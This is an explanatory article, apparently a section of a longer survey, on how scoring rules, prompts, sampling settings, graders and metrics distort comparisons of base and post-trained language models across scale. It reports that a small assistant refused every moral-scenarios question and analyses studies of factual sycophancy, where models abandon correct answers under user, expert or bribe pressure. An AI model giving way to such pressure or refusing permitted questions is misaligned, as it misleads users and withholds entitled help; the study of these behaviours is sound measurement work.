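| 70 billion | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |

From the smallest assistant to the largest, accuracy rose by 19.0 points when scored by first token and by 14.6 points when scored by written answer. First-token scoring made the assistants' curve steeper because it underrated the smaller assistants more. Scoring written answers can also underestimate what a model knows. The smallest assistant's written-answer score on MMLU's moral scenarios section was zero because it refused every question.

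A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested whether first-token or written answers were more stable under small changes to the question, such as typing errors or a new order of options. Written answers were more stable in models where the two often disagreed, but there was little difference in Mistral-7B, where they disagreed on only 10.2% of questions. Gemma-7B had the largest accuracy gap, scoring 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer. Because Gemma often began its response with "Answer" and the Llama models with a space, the researchers also read the letter probabilities one or two tokens later. This made the first-token method's choices slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

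### Errors in extracting the answer

Generation scoring depends on the program that extracts the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read 1,000 responses from eight assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then compared the answers those people identified with the ones extracted automatically. The human readers agreed with each other at 98.5 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and on which 100 is perfect.

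| Method | Fixed answer format | Free answer | Free answer with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 94.1 | 74.7 | not applicable |
| Pattern matching | 97.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Language model (xFinder-Llama) | 98.4 | 95.8 | 89.7 |

A prompt that demands a fixed format makes answers easier to extract, but it can also lower the score, because models often do better when they can reason first. Extracting answers with a language model can fail too. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses in which the reasoning supports one option and the last line gives another. The human readers treated such responses as invalid, but the language model that did best at extraction marked only 1.9% of them invalid.

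Extraction errors can distort the shape of a scaling curve if they vary with model size, and *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) found that they can do so very unevenly. The researchers asked 36 assistants to end with a line giving the final answer, and compared pattern matching with the verdicts of a language model that agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tests, pattern matching lowered the Qwen-3 models' scores by 20.8 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 3.2 at 4 billion, 7.0 at 8 billion, 19.3 at 14 billion and 23.8 at 32 billion. At 32 billion, nearly all of the loss came from answers that the program extracted but failed to match with the correct one.

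True accuracy would thus have to improve by more than 20.6 points between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters before the measured curve rose at all. The Gemma-3 assistants lost almost no accuracy to extraction errors at any size, so a standard adjustment cannot correct the problem. If the base models are scored by likelihood, they have no extraction errors, so all of this distortion goes into D.

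### Is likelihood the fairer measure?

One response to these problems is to score both base models and assistants by likelihood, since both assign probabilities to text. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) argues that likelihood scoring is practical because it needs no program to extract answers, gives the same result on every run, and compares all the options directly. It also doesn't require a base model to follow instructions.

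However, the same formula can measure different things in the two models. A base model's probability for "B" is an estimate of how often "B" would come next in text like the prompt. After RLHF, an assistant's probability for "B" reflects its tendency to begin a reply with "B". In the invented example, that probability was low because the model was more likely to begin with "Sure". Post-training also tends to widen the gaps between log-probabilities, which affects metrics that use the size of a gap and not just the order of the options.

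*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) provides evidence that the change goes beyond the first few words. RLHF models were worse than their base models at predicting text, and poor even at ranking which text was likely. The lost ability was hard to recover through further pretraining on the kinds of text used in the test, even for chat data, which resembles their post-training data.

The results of Bondielli and colleagues somewhat support scoring by likelihood. Instruction tuning hardly changed how well models ranked statements, so it probably didn't scramble their probabilities completely. A model can become worse at predicting ordinary text and still rank a true statement above a false one with nearly the same wording. Likelihood comparisons are therefore more reliable for closely matched statements than for the first token of a reply, though the flat curve means they may miss much of what scale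 improves.

Neither scoring rule has a fixed bias that could be subtracted, because the gap between them varies in size and direction across models. On cybersecurity questions, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by likelihood and 45.7% by generation, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by likelihood and 85.9% by generation. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the gap was 56 points for a Qwen model, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. The 56-point gap came from reading the probabilities at a position that did not suit the prompt's template. The scoring rule can also change how base models rank. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-7B slightly beat Qwen-2.5-3B on MMLU by likelihood but lost to it by generation.

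Some assistants cannot be scored by likelihood. The cybersecurity study had to leave GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 out of its likelihood comparison because their interfaces did not supply the necessary probabilities. A researcher with access to the models can score each one both ways and calculate D separately under each rule. If the two values disagree, the result depends on the scoring rule, and a claim about post-training needs better evidence. Base models can be scored on generated answers only if the prompt gets them to answer the question, which often takes a few worked examples.

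## Prompts, worked examples, sampling and answer extraction

If a base model gets worked examples in its prompt, the researcher has to decide whether the assistant should get them too. More generally, the researcher has to choose between giving both models the same prompt and giving each the format that suits it. Developers train assistants on text in which special markers, called a chat template, separate the user's turns from the model's. A base model may have seen few such markers, so if both models get the same prompt, its format will be unfamiliar to one of them. If the formats differ, the prompt changes along with the post-training, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

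### Identical prompts and native prompts

Suppose that post-training has no effect on ability, so base models and assistants both have a true accuracy of 50% at a small size and 70% at a large one. The true D is then zero. Suppose also that a plain-text prompt lowers the measured accuracy of assistants by 10 points at the small size and 2 at the large one, and that a chat template lowers that of base models by 20 points at the small size and 5 at the large one.

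| Prompt for base models | Prompt for assistants | Base, small to large | Assistant, small to large | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Plain text | 50 to 70 | 40 to 68 | +8 |
| Chat template | Chat template | 30 to 65 | 50 to 70 | −15 |
| Plain text | Chat template | 50 to 70 | 50 to 70 | 0 |

The two comparisons that use identical prompts give opposite answers, and both are wrong. The comparison with native prompts, in the bottom row, gives the right answer, but only because neither prompt helps its model. Prompts for assistants often include extra instructions, such as to reason step by step. If that instruction added 3 points for the small assistant and 12 for the large one, D would come out as 9, and a researcher might credit post-training with an effect of the prompt. This matters for the causal question, though it may not matter to someone who wants to know what users will experience,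 since users get the template too.

The penalties in this example shrink with model size, which is to be expected because a large base model can often work out what a prompt requires from fewer hints and may have learned more from the few chat transcripts in its training data. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested many models without worked examples on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and a similar effect probably influenced their results. The Qwen2.5 base model scored 3.3% at 1.5 billion parameters and 64.6% at 7 billion, while the instruction-tuned versions scored 57.5% and 77.1%. Tuning seems to add 54 points at the smaller size and 12.5 at the larger. In Qwen2.5-Math, a version specialized in mathematics, it adds 23.0 and 18.6 points at those sizes. As with answering by letter, much of the small general-purpose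 model's gain probably comes from learning the expected format.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used the same prompt for 41 base and instruction-tuned models, then checked how this choice had affected the results. The models read short stories about mistaken beliefs. In one, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The story stops just before naming the place where David thinks the wine is, and the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to "garage" and "fridge". Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and instruction tuning made no significant difference.

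Plain text might have put the tuned models at a disadvantage, so Trott and colleagues re-tested all 21 with a direct question in each model's own chat template. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%. The best models did not improve, so the gain probably went to weaker and generally smaller ones. If so, the plain-text prompt had made the tuned curve slightly too steep. The researchers did not ask the base models the direct questions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from asking a question and how much from the template.

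### Zero examples or eight

Worked examples can have a much larger effect. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions, at sizes from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. These are some of their results on the GSM8K school mathematics problems, again with 20 attempts allowed at each:

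| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 97.7% | 67.9% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi-K2, 1 trillion | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

The tuned Llama 3 model trails its base model by 32.67 points without examples, but by less than 4 with eight. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models in the table, D is −29 points without examples and about −1 with them, and the tuned curve changes direction between the two prompts. Here the loss from the less helpful prompt grew with model size, from 1 point to 30, so researchers cannot assume that larger models will always lose less.

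The zero-example scores probably don't measure ability. The five largest tuned models, from three developers besides Qwen, all scored between 58% and 70%, far below a tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters. The prompt asked for the reasoning and a short answer inside JSON, a structured data format. Errors in how the larger models filled in the JSON, or in how the program read it, could produce this pattern. Munjal and colleagues suggest instead that instruction tuning makes models' reasoning depend more on examples. Choosing between these explanations would require reading the models' raw outputs.

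The study also gave base models a better way of producing their 20 attempts. For each problem, the researchers took the base model's 20 most probable first tokens and let it continue from each one, which guarantees 20 different openings. They sampled the tuned models 20 times at a temperature of 0.05. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a lower temperature makes the output less random. At 0.05 the power is 20, so if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the model picks the second only about 3 times in 10,000. The tuned models therefore mostly repeated the same attempt.

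This difference in sampling cannot explain most of the zero-example gap, because the sampling still differed when eight examples nearly closed that gap. It could explain the smaller gaps that remained, including the narrow win for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. Munjal and colleagues left a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

Their results on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations on which base models mostly did better, need checking before anyone relies on them. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama 3 3B come from different developers but have identical scores in six of seven categories. In another table, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with one example has the same scores as the 8-billion-parameter base model with no examples.

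### Sampling settings

Even with the prompt fixed, other settings can move a score by more than many claimed effects of post-training. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied them one at a time on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and found the largest effects on two mathematics contests with only 30 and 40 problems:

| What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 5 to 15 points |
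| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes the least probable tokens | Up to 8 points |
| Computer hardware | Up to 8 points |
| Evaluation software | Usually 1 to 2 points |

Differences between random seeds average out over repeated runs. D combines four scores. If each score varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, a D calculated from single runs has a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging ten runs of each model, which Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend as a minimum for small tests, reduces this to about 3 points.

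Averaging over repeated samples does not remove the effect of temperature. Reinforcement learning often concentrates a model's probability on fewer continuations, so at the same temperature a base model's samples can differ more from its most likely answer than an assistant's do. Length limits can favor base models, because models that reason at length are more likely to reach the limit before finishing. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the best temperature and top-p for each model separately and setting a generous length limit.

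Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, point out that papers often give a model trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at a problem and count any success, but give its base model only one or five attempts.

### Baselines measured too low

When a test underrates the base model, later training looks more effective than it is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most of these papers reported a score for the starting model that was well below the figure from its developer or from the standardized tests of Hochlehnert and colleagues. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when the starting model was tested properly.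 Likely causes included unsuitable temperatures, tight length limits and answer formats that the base model did not follow.

One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards and by 28.8 points when trained with rewards for correct answers. The paper's baseline was about 49%, but the model's standardized score is 64.3%. Measured from the higher baseline, the gains shrink to about 6 and 14 points, and random rewards produce less than half the gain of correct-answer rewards, rather than three-quarters. Another of the seven reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example raised its score from 36.0% to 73.6%. That model's standardized score is 51.7%, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9.

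Both baselines are too low by about 15 points. Equal errors cancel out of D, so these papers could overstate the effect of reinforcement learning and still give a fair idea of how that effect changes with model size. The errors may match only by chance, though, because the two papers used different settings.

The corrected gains also assume that a better test would not have raised the trained models' scores, since Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not re-run those models. If a better test had raised their scores by 15 points as well, the original gains would stand. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the trained Qwen models would have improved that much. In that study, the official chat template sharply lowered the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model's score, and reinforcement learning mostly restored it to its level without the template. A test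 that avoided the template would therefore have helped the base model much more than the trained one.

Reinforcement learning still had an effect under standardized conditions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the Oat-Zero method raised MATH-500 scores from 51.7% to 73.5% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 64.3% to 79.4% at 7 billion. The gain was 6.7 points smaller for the larger model (D = −6.7), although the smaller base model's score varied by several points between runs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews rival explanations for why random rewards help at all, including memorized test questions, and leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and training settings.

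### Graders and missing answers

The choice of grading program can also change D. On MATH-500, Munjal and colleagues graded the same outputs with a standard rule-based program and with Math-Verify, which is designed to recognize equivalent mathematical expressions. The base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version under the standard grader, but only 0.8 points higher under Math-Verify. From 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the tuned Qwen3 curve is flat at 78.0% under the standard grader but rises by 5.4 points under Math-Verify. D is −13.8 under the standard grader and −6.0 under Math-Verify.

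Neither program is a reliable reference. Munjal and colleagues read some of the outputs themselves and found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct fraction because the model used a different typesetting command for it, and that both programs had rejected "C" where the answer key had "(C)". Small details of the code can also affect scores. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a step in the Qwen2.5-Math grading code that searches the rest of the response for a letter if a multiple-choice question has no usable answer in the expected place. Another laboratory could copy the extraction function, miss that step, and get lower scores from the same text.

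Researchers must also decide how to score a response that contains no answer. Tu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a model of the same size fine-tuned on reasoning. The number of factual questions without an extractable answer fell from 1,136 to 102, but accuracy on shared questions, those that both models answered, fell from 12.5% to 10.5%. If missing answers count as wrong, a model can gain points just by answering more often. In a larger pair, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, missing answers fell from 480 to 81 and accuracy on shared questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6%. Tu and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on shared questions next to the overall score, which would show how much of a difference in slopes comes from how often each model answers.

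### Grids, best scores and ranges

A full grid tests every model with every prompt, so base models and assistants each get both the chat template and plain text. It shows how much each format lowers each model's score at each size. In the invented example, it would show that the chat template lowers the small base model's score by 20 points and the large one's by 5, so the researcher would know not to compare slopes under that template. Trott and colleagues completed three of the four cells, all but base models answering questions. The grid does not establish which cell to believe, and averaging over it can introduce a new bias. If four of five prompts are plain text, the average favors base models. Averaging also gives weight to prompts that nobody would use in practice.

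Another option is to test each model under several protocols and keep its best score. OLMES does this with two scoring rules. *No Second Run* (2026) uses a wider set of protocols, including likelihood scoring, worked examples and direct instructions, to follow the progress of a 30-billion-parameter base model as it trained. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the highest-scoring protocol changed during training, so any single protocol would have underrated the model at some point. Taking the maximum removes much of the penalty for an unfamiliar format, and it suits questions about what a model can do.

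Reporting a model's best score across several protocols biases the result upward, because the maximum favors lucky results. Consider a small model that guesses on 500 questions with four options. Its score under any one protocol averages 25%, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If five protocols gave independent results, the best of them would average about 27%, and the model would appear to perform above chance. A large model that does far better under one protocol than under all the others gets almost no boost, so the bias can flatten a scaling curve. Choosing the protocol on half of the questions and reporting the score on the other half removes this bias.

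Base models and assistants also need to be tested under the same number of protocols. In its main comparison of seven base models, *No Second Run* reports the best score over several protocols for Google's Gemma-4, because that model was unusually sensitive to the prompt, but tests the other six under default settings. Gemma-4 still came last, with an average of 55.7%, so the extra protocols did not improve its rank. The same inequality between base models and assistants would bias the estimated effect of post-training, and would also bias D if the inequality changed with model size.

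A disposition such as sycophancy has no best score, because neither the most nor the least flattering response is the correct one. Reporting the range works for both abilities and dispositions. The researcher calculates D separately under each protocol and reports the lowest and highest values, which for the Qwen3 models on GSM8K would be −29 and about −1. The sign of D is stable in those two tests, but its size is not. Combining the lowest score of one model with the highest of another would exaggerate the uncertainty, because no single protocol produced that combination.

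Unlike a confidence interval, a range across prompts usually widens as researchers add prompts, and one broken prompt can make it too wide to be useful. Researchers need to set the rules for excluding prompts before seeing the results, so that they can't drop whichever ones they dislike. For example, they could exclude any prompt under which more than a fixed share of responses contain no readable answer. However, small base models will fail such a rule most often, and excluding them removes the low end of the curve.

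## How the choice of metric changes the slope of a curve

After settling the prompt and the scoring rule, a researcher still has to choose a metric to plot the results. Many metrics have a pass mark or a ceiling, and a model can improve a lot below the pass mark or at the ceiling without changing its score. The same answers can therefore produce a steep curve, a flat one, or one that slopes the other way, depending on the metric.

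### Margins, shifts and flips

In tests of factual sycophancy, a model that favors the right answer comes under pressure to give a wrong one. The usual metric is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the pressure succeeds. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, split each flip into two parts. For a question with a right answer and a wrong one, they define the margin as

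S = ln P(right answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

S₀ is the margin under a neutral prompt, and ΔS is the amount by which pressure changes that margin. A model flips if S₀ is above 0 but S₀ + ΔS is below 0.

Suppose that a small and a large base model answer the same question:

| Model | Neutral margin S₀ | Shift ΔS | Margin under pressure | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small base | 2 | −3 | −1 | Yes |
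| Large base | 5 | −5.5 | −0.5 | Yes |

Both models flip, so a curve of flip rates would be flat. A curve of final margins would rise with size, because the large model still gives the right answer 38% of the probability it divides between the two answers, against 27% for the small model. A curve of shifts would make the large model look easier to influence, because pressure moved its margin by 5.5, against 3 for the small model.

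The flip rate over many questions depends on how many margins are close enough to zero for pressure to change their sign. Increases in the other margins do not affect it.

### A base trend that flip rates hide

De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open-weight models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question and two lettered options, and the researchers balanced their order. They kept only cases in which the model preferred the right answer under the neutral prompt and had produced it at least once in 20 free-form attempts.

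They then applied 13 kinds of social pressure. In eight, the wrong answer was endorsed by a user with one of four degrees of certainty, an expert, a random person, or a majority, or was backed by a bribe. Flip rates for these ranged from 17% for a very unsure user to 55% for an expert. The other five added social context, such as that the user might be a professor, without endorsing an answer, and flipped fewer than 1% of answers.

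The flip rate fell clearly with size among instruction-tuned models but showed no significant trend among base models. For the base models, the margins show a different pattern. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same family on the same questions. A positive change in the shift means that the larger model moved less toward the wrong answer.

| Larger model compared with smaller | Base | Instruction-tuned |
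|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a higher margin under pressure | 81.0% | 94.1% |
| Median change in neutral margin | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Median change in shift | −0.85 | +1.44 |
| Median change in margin under pressure | +2.19 | +9.55 |

Larger base models favored the truth more strongly but also moved slightly further under pressure, as in the invented case. Larger tuned models improved on both measures. The choice of metric therefore changes the apparent effect of post-training. Post-training appears to create a benefit of scale that base models lack when we measure flip rates, but only to strengthen an existing benefit when we measure margins.

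The flat base curve is also weaker evidence than it looks. On the shared questions, the larger base model held firm in 716 cases where the smaller one flipped, and flipped in only 129 where the smaller one held firm, so it improved on flips as well as margins. The trend test may have missed this partly because De Marez and colleagues ran it within quarters of each model's own cases, ranked by margin, so it compared different questions across models. The test is also limited by the number of models, since with about two dozen base models, a rank correlation has to reach roughly 0.4 to be significant.

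The margins are computed from the probabilities of answer letters, and small base models are often bad at answering with letters. Some of the growth in base models' margins may therefore reflect better handling of the format rather than firmer knowledge.

### Why raw margins mislead

Margins are differences in log-probability, or logits, and post-training stretches this scale. The standard deviation of the neutral margins was 3.9 times as large in the tuned models as in the base models.

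Stretching the small base model's numbers by a factor of 3.9 moves its neutral margin from 2 to 7.8, its shift from −3 to −11.7, and its margin under pressure from −1 to −3.9. The model's answers stay the same, but the raw numbers now make it look more knowledgeable, more easily swayed, and further from the truth under pressure.

The choice of metric accounts for an apparent drawback of instruction tuning. Pressure moved tuned models a median of 2.67 logits further toward the wrong answer than their base versions. When De Marez and colleagues divided each model's shifts by the standard deviation of its own neutral margins, the difference changed sign, to 0.15 standard deviations in the tuned models' favor, and was too small to distinguish from zero once they allowed for the choice of models. The gain in neutral margin remained after the same scaling, at 10.75 logits or 1.10 standard deviations.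 Instruction tuning thus seems to protect models mainly by making them favor the truth more strongly before any pressure is applied.

Stretching can also inflate the 81.0% figure for base models. If a model still favors the truth under pressure, a wider scale raises its margin without making it more robust. Most base answers survive pressure, so if larger base models have wider scales, they will win many of these comparisons for that reason alone. But multiplying a margin by a positive number cannot change its sign, so stretching cannot produce or prevent flips. The 716 rescues against 129 losses are therefore better evidence that greater size helps base models.

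### An average that depends on which models are in it

The effect of instruction tuning on the flip rate reverses with size. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with their tuned versions, measuring each model's flip rate under the kind of pressure that was most effective on it. The tuned model was more robust in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. In pairs below 7 billion parameters, tuning raised the flip rate by a median of 42 points where it hurt and lowered it by a median of 9 points where it helped.

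Tuning lowered the flip rate on identical cases from 23.3% to 16.3%, averaged over all kinds of pressure that endorse a wrong answer. The average covers 28,704 comparisons, but only 87 distinct questions and 23 pairs of models. The 7-point benefit held up when the researchers resampled the questions (95% interval 5.2 to 8.9 points), but not when they treated the model pairs as the sample.

Resampling questions shows that these 23 pairs would probably give a similar average on other questions of the same kind. The average might differ for other models, as resampling pairs shows, because it depends on the mix of sizes. A sample with more small models could show no benefit or even harm. The 7 points therefore describe this collection of models, not a constant effect of instruction tuning that one could subtract from any assistant's curve.

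The effect of tuning on the flip rate also depends on the kind of pressure. Tuning lowered the flip rate by 9.1 points when a user asserted the wrong answer, by 6.3 points when an expert, a random person or a majority endorsed it, and by only 0.7 points when the user offered a bribe. The gain in neutral margin was the same in all three cases, because neutral margin is measured before any pressure is applied. Under bribery, tuned models ended with a median margin 7.19 logits higher than base models. But among answers with margins near zero, tuning rescued 327 and lost 301, so the flip rate hardly changed.

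### Yes/no scores and whole-distribution scores

A change of metric can also reverse the slope of a curve. Merrill and colleagues found this with ForecastBench-Sim, a forecasting test based on the strategy game Freeciv. Computer players play a game up to a chosen turn. A language model then reads a report on the game and forecasts quantities such as a civilization's population or the gold in its treasury.

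Some questions ask for the probability p of a yes/no event, such as whether the treasury will exceed its current level. The researchers scored these with the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Other questions ask for a whole distribution of possible values. For these they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

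Here y is the actual value, F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and the bracket equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is the Brier score added up over every threshold z, and lower scores are better for both.

Suppose a treasury holds 100 gold and will later hold 200. A cautious model gives a 50% chance of 80 and a 50% chance of 300, while a bold one gives a 10% chance of 80 and a 90% chance of 10,000.

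| Forecast | Chance of exceeding 100 | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 0.25 | 55 |
| Bold | 90% | 0.01 | 7,939 |

The bold forecast scores better on the yes/no question because the treasury did grow. Its CRPS is very poor because it gave a 90% chance to a value fifty times too high, and the error counts at every threshold from 200 to 10,000.

The real forecasts showed the same pattern. Merrill and colleagues ranked 28 models by a general index of capability and correlated the ranking with forecast accuracy. When they measured accuracy by CRPS, the correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon but −0.42 at the longest, where more capable models tended to do worse. The correlation was +0.45 on the yes/no questions.

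The two kinds of question might differ in difficulty. To rule this out, the researchers converted the distribution forecasts into yes/no forecasts of whether the value would exceed the median outcome. On the four types of question where declines were common, the same forecasts gave +0.50 when scored as yes/no forecasts and −0.51 when scored by CRPS.

The reversal comes from the upper end of the forecasts. More capable models raised their high estimates to follow rapid growth but left their low estimates where they were. This was partly an improvement, because the models' 90th-percentile estimates exceeded the true value only 61% of the time on average, rather than the correct 90%, and the more capable models came closer to 90%. But when growth stopped, their high estimates were much too high, and the CRPS penalized the distance.

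Scoring forecasts at several thresholds may not reveal the problem. On historical measles data, Merrill and colleagues tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes. More capable models scored better at all nine but worse on CRPS. Since CRPS adds up the errors at all thresholds, most of the extra error probably lay above the 90th percentile. A yes/no score at a threshold that high would matter to a hospital planning for the worst case, but much less to someone who only wants to know whether cases will rise.

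These correlations describe assistants that vary in capability, not base models that vary in size, so they do not give a value for D.

### Llama 3.1 and the missing chat template

Merrill and colleagues did compare base and post-trained models in their Llama 3.1 experiment on simulated epidemics. These are the results at the longest horizon, 210 steps ahead, together with those for the linear control series:

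| Series and model size | Median CRPS, base | Median CRPS, post-trained | Error at least ten times larger after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 41% of series |
| Epidemic, 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 63% of series |
| Linear, 70 billion | 5.29 | 6.39 | 0% |
| Linear, 405 billion | 5.40 | 5.42 | 0% |

On the epidemics, the larger base model did worse than the smaller one, and post-training made this trend much steeper. Someone who saw only the base results would have correctly predicted the direction of the trend in the post-trained models but badly underestimated its size.

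The choice of summary statistic matters even when the score is the same. At 70 billion parameters, post-training raised the median error by only 19%, but it made the trimmed mean, which averages the errors after dropping the highest and lowest 10%, 360 times larger. The two statistics differ so much because the damage at that size was limited to a minority of series. At 405 billion parameters, post-training also damaged the typical series, and the median error became 34 times larger.

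The bare-number prompt could still explain some or all of the interaction, if the lack of a chat template harmed the post-trained model more at 405 billion parameters. The linear control is evidence against a general handicap, and short forecasts of the epidemics also look normal. At 16 steps ahead, post-training did not increase the error tenfold on any series at either size. The missing template would therefore have to do harm only in long continuations of fast-growing numbers. This is possible, because a model that continues its own output can compound an early mistake, and an exponential trend magnifies it.

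Nobody has tested this explanation. A direct test would be to prompt the two post-trained models for the same forecasts inside their chat template. If the extra damage at 405 billion parameters disappeared, the missing template would be the likely cause. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not carry over to the structured forecasts they used in their main tests.

### How the number of attempts bends a curve

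In mathematics and programming, researchers often let a model try each problem several times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For example, with 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

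The formula compresses high success rates, so D depends on k. Suppose all problems are equally hard, and the chance of success per attempt rises from 1% for the small base model to 5% for the large one, and from 20% for the small assistant to 40% for the large one.

| Attempts | Base, small to large | Assistant, small to large | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% to 5.0% | 20.0% to 40.0% | +16.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% to 40.1% | 89.3% to 99.4% | −20.4 |
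| 256 | 92.4% to 100.0% | 100.0% to 100.0% | −7.6 |

Post-training appears to steepen the curve when each model gets one attempt and to flatten it when each gets ten. The post-trained models never score below the base models, but with ten attempts they have almost no room to improve.

A base model can overtake its post-trained version as the number of attempts grows only if the problems differ in difficulty. Suppose that a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and that reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But the trained model can never solve the second problem, while the base model solves both given enough attempts, and its average pass@k is higher from k = 7 onward.

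Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported such crossovers on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of science and mathematics problems, Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. They also trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters themselves and followed it on 821 competition problems that they had held out of training:

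| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions the base model could already find, but adds no new ones and loses some. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions outperformed its base model at every k.

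Part of the pattern may come from the prompt. Yue and colleagues gave both models the same instructions without worked examples, and they note that base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Such failures lower pass@1 far more than pass@256. If half of a base model's correct answers are unreadable, its pass@1 drops by half, but it will usually still produce a readable correct answer in 256 attempts. A better prompt might raise the start of the base curve and barely change the end, which would make the gain from training look smaller without removing the crossover.

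### Lucky guesses and lost problems

With many attempts, a model can also be right by luck. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would solve about 64% of the problems at k = 1,024. Language models do not guess uniformly, but flawed reasoning can still lead them to the right number.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. By this stricter metric, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, whereas the base model caught up under ordinary pass@k. The advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and there was no improvement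 on Minerva.

A separate language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning, checking each solution several times. Wen and colleagues inspected some of its verdicts by hand, but a judge that occasionally accepts bad reasoning could still do so somewhere in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had also looked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems that their 7-billion-parameter base model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K and for 5 of 6 in AIME. Guessing may therefore explain some crossovers, but probably not all.

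A fall in pass@256 also does not show that the model learned nothing new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that pass@256 is already close to 100% for a problem that the model solves on one attempt in eight. More training on that problem cannot raise the score, but it can make the model's answers less varied and cost it other problems. (They assume that one observed success in eight attempts implies a comfortable success rate. A model with a true rate of 1% will sometimes get one too, and its pass@256 is only 92%.)

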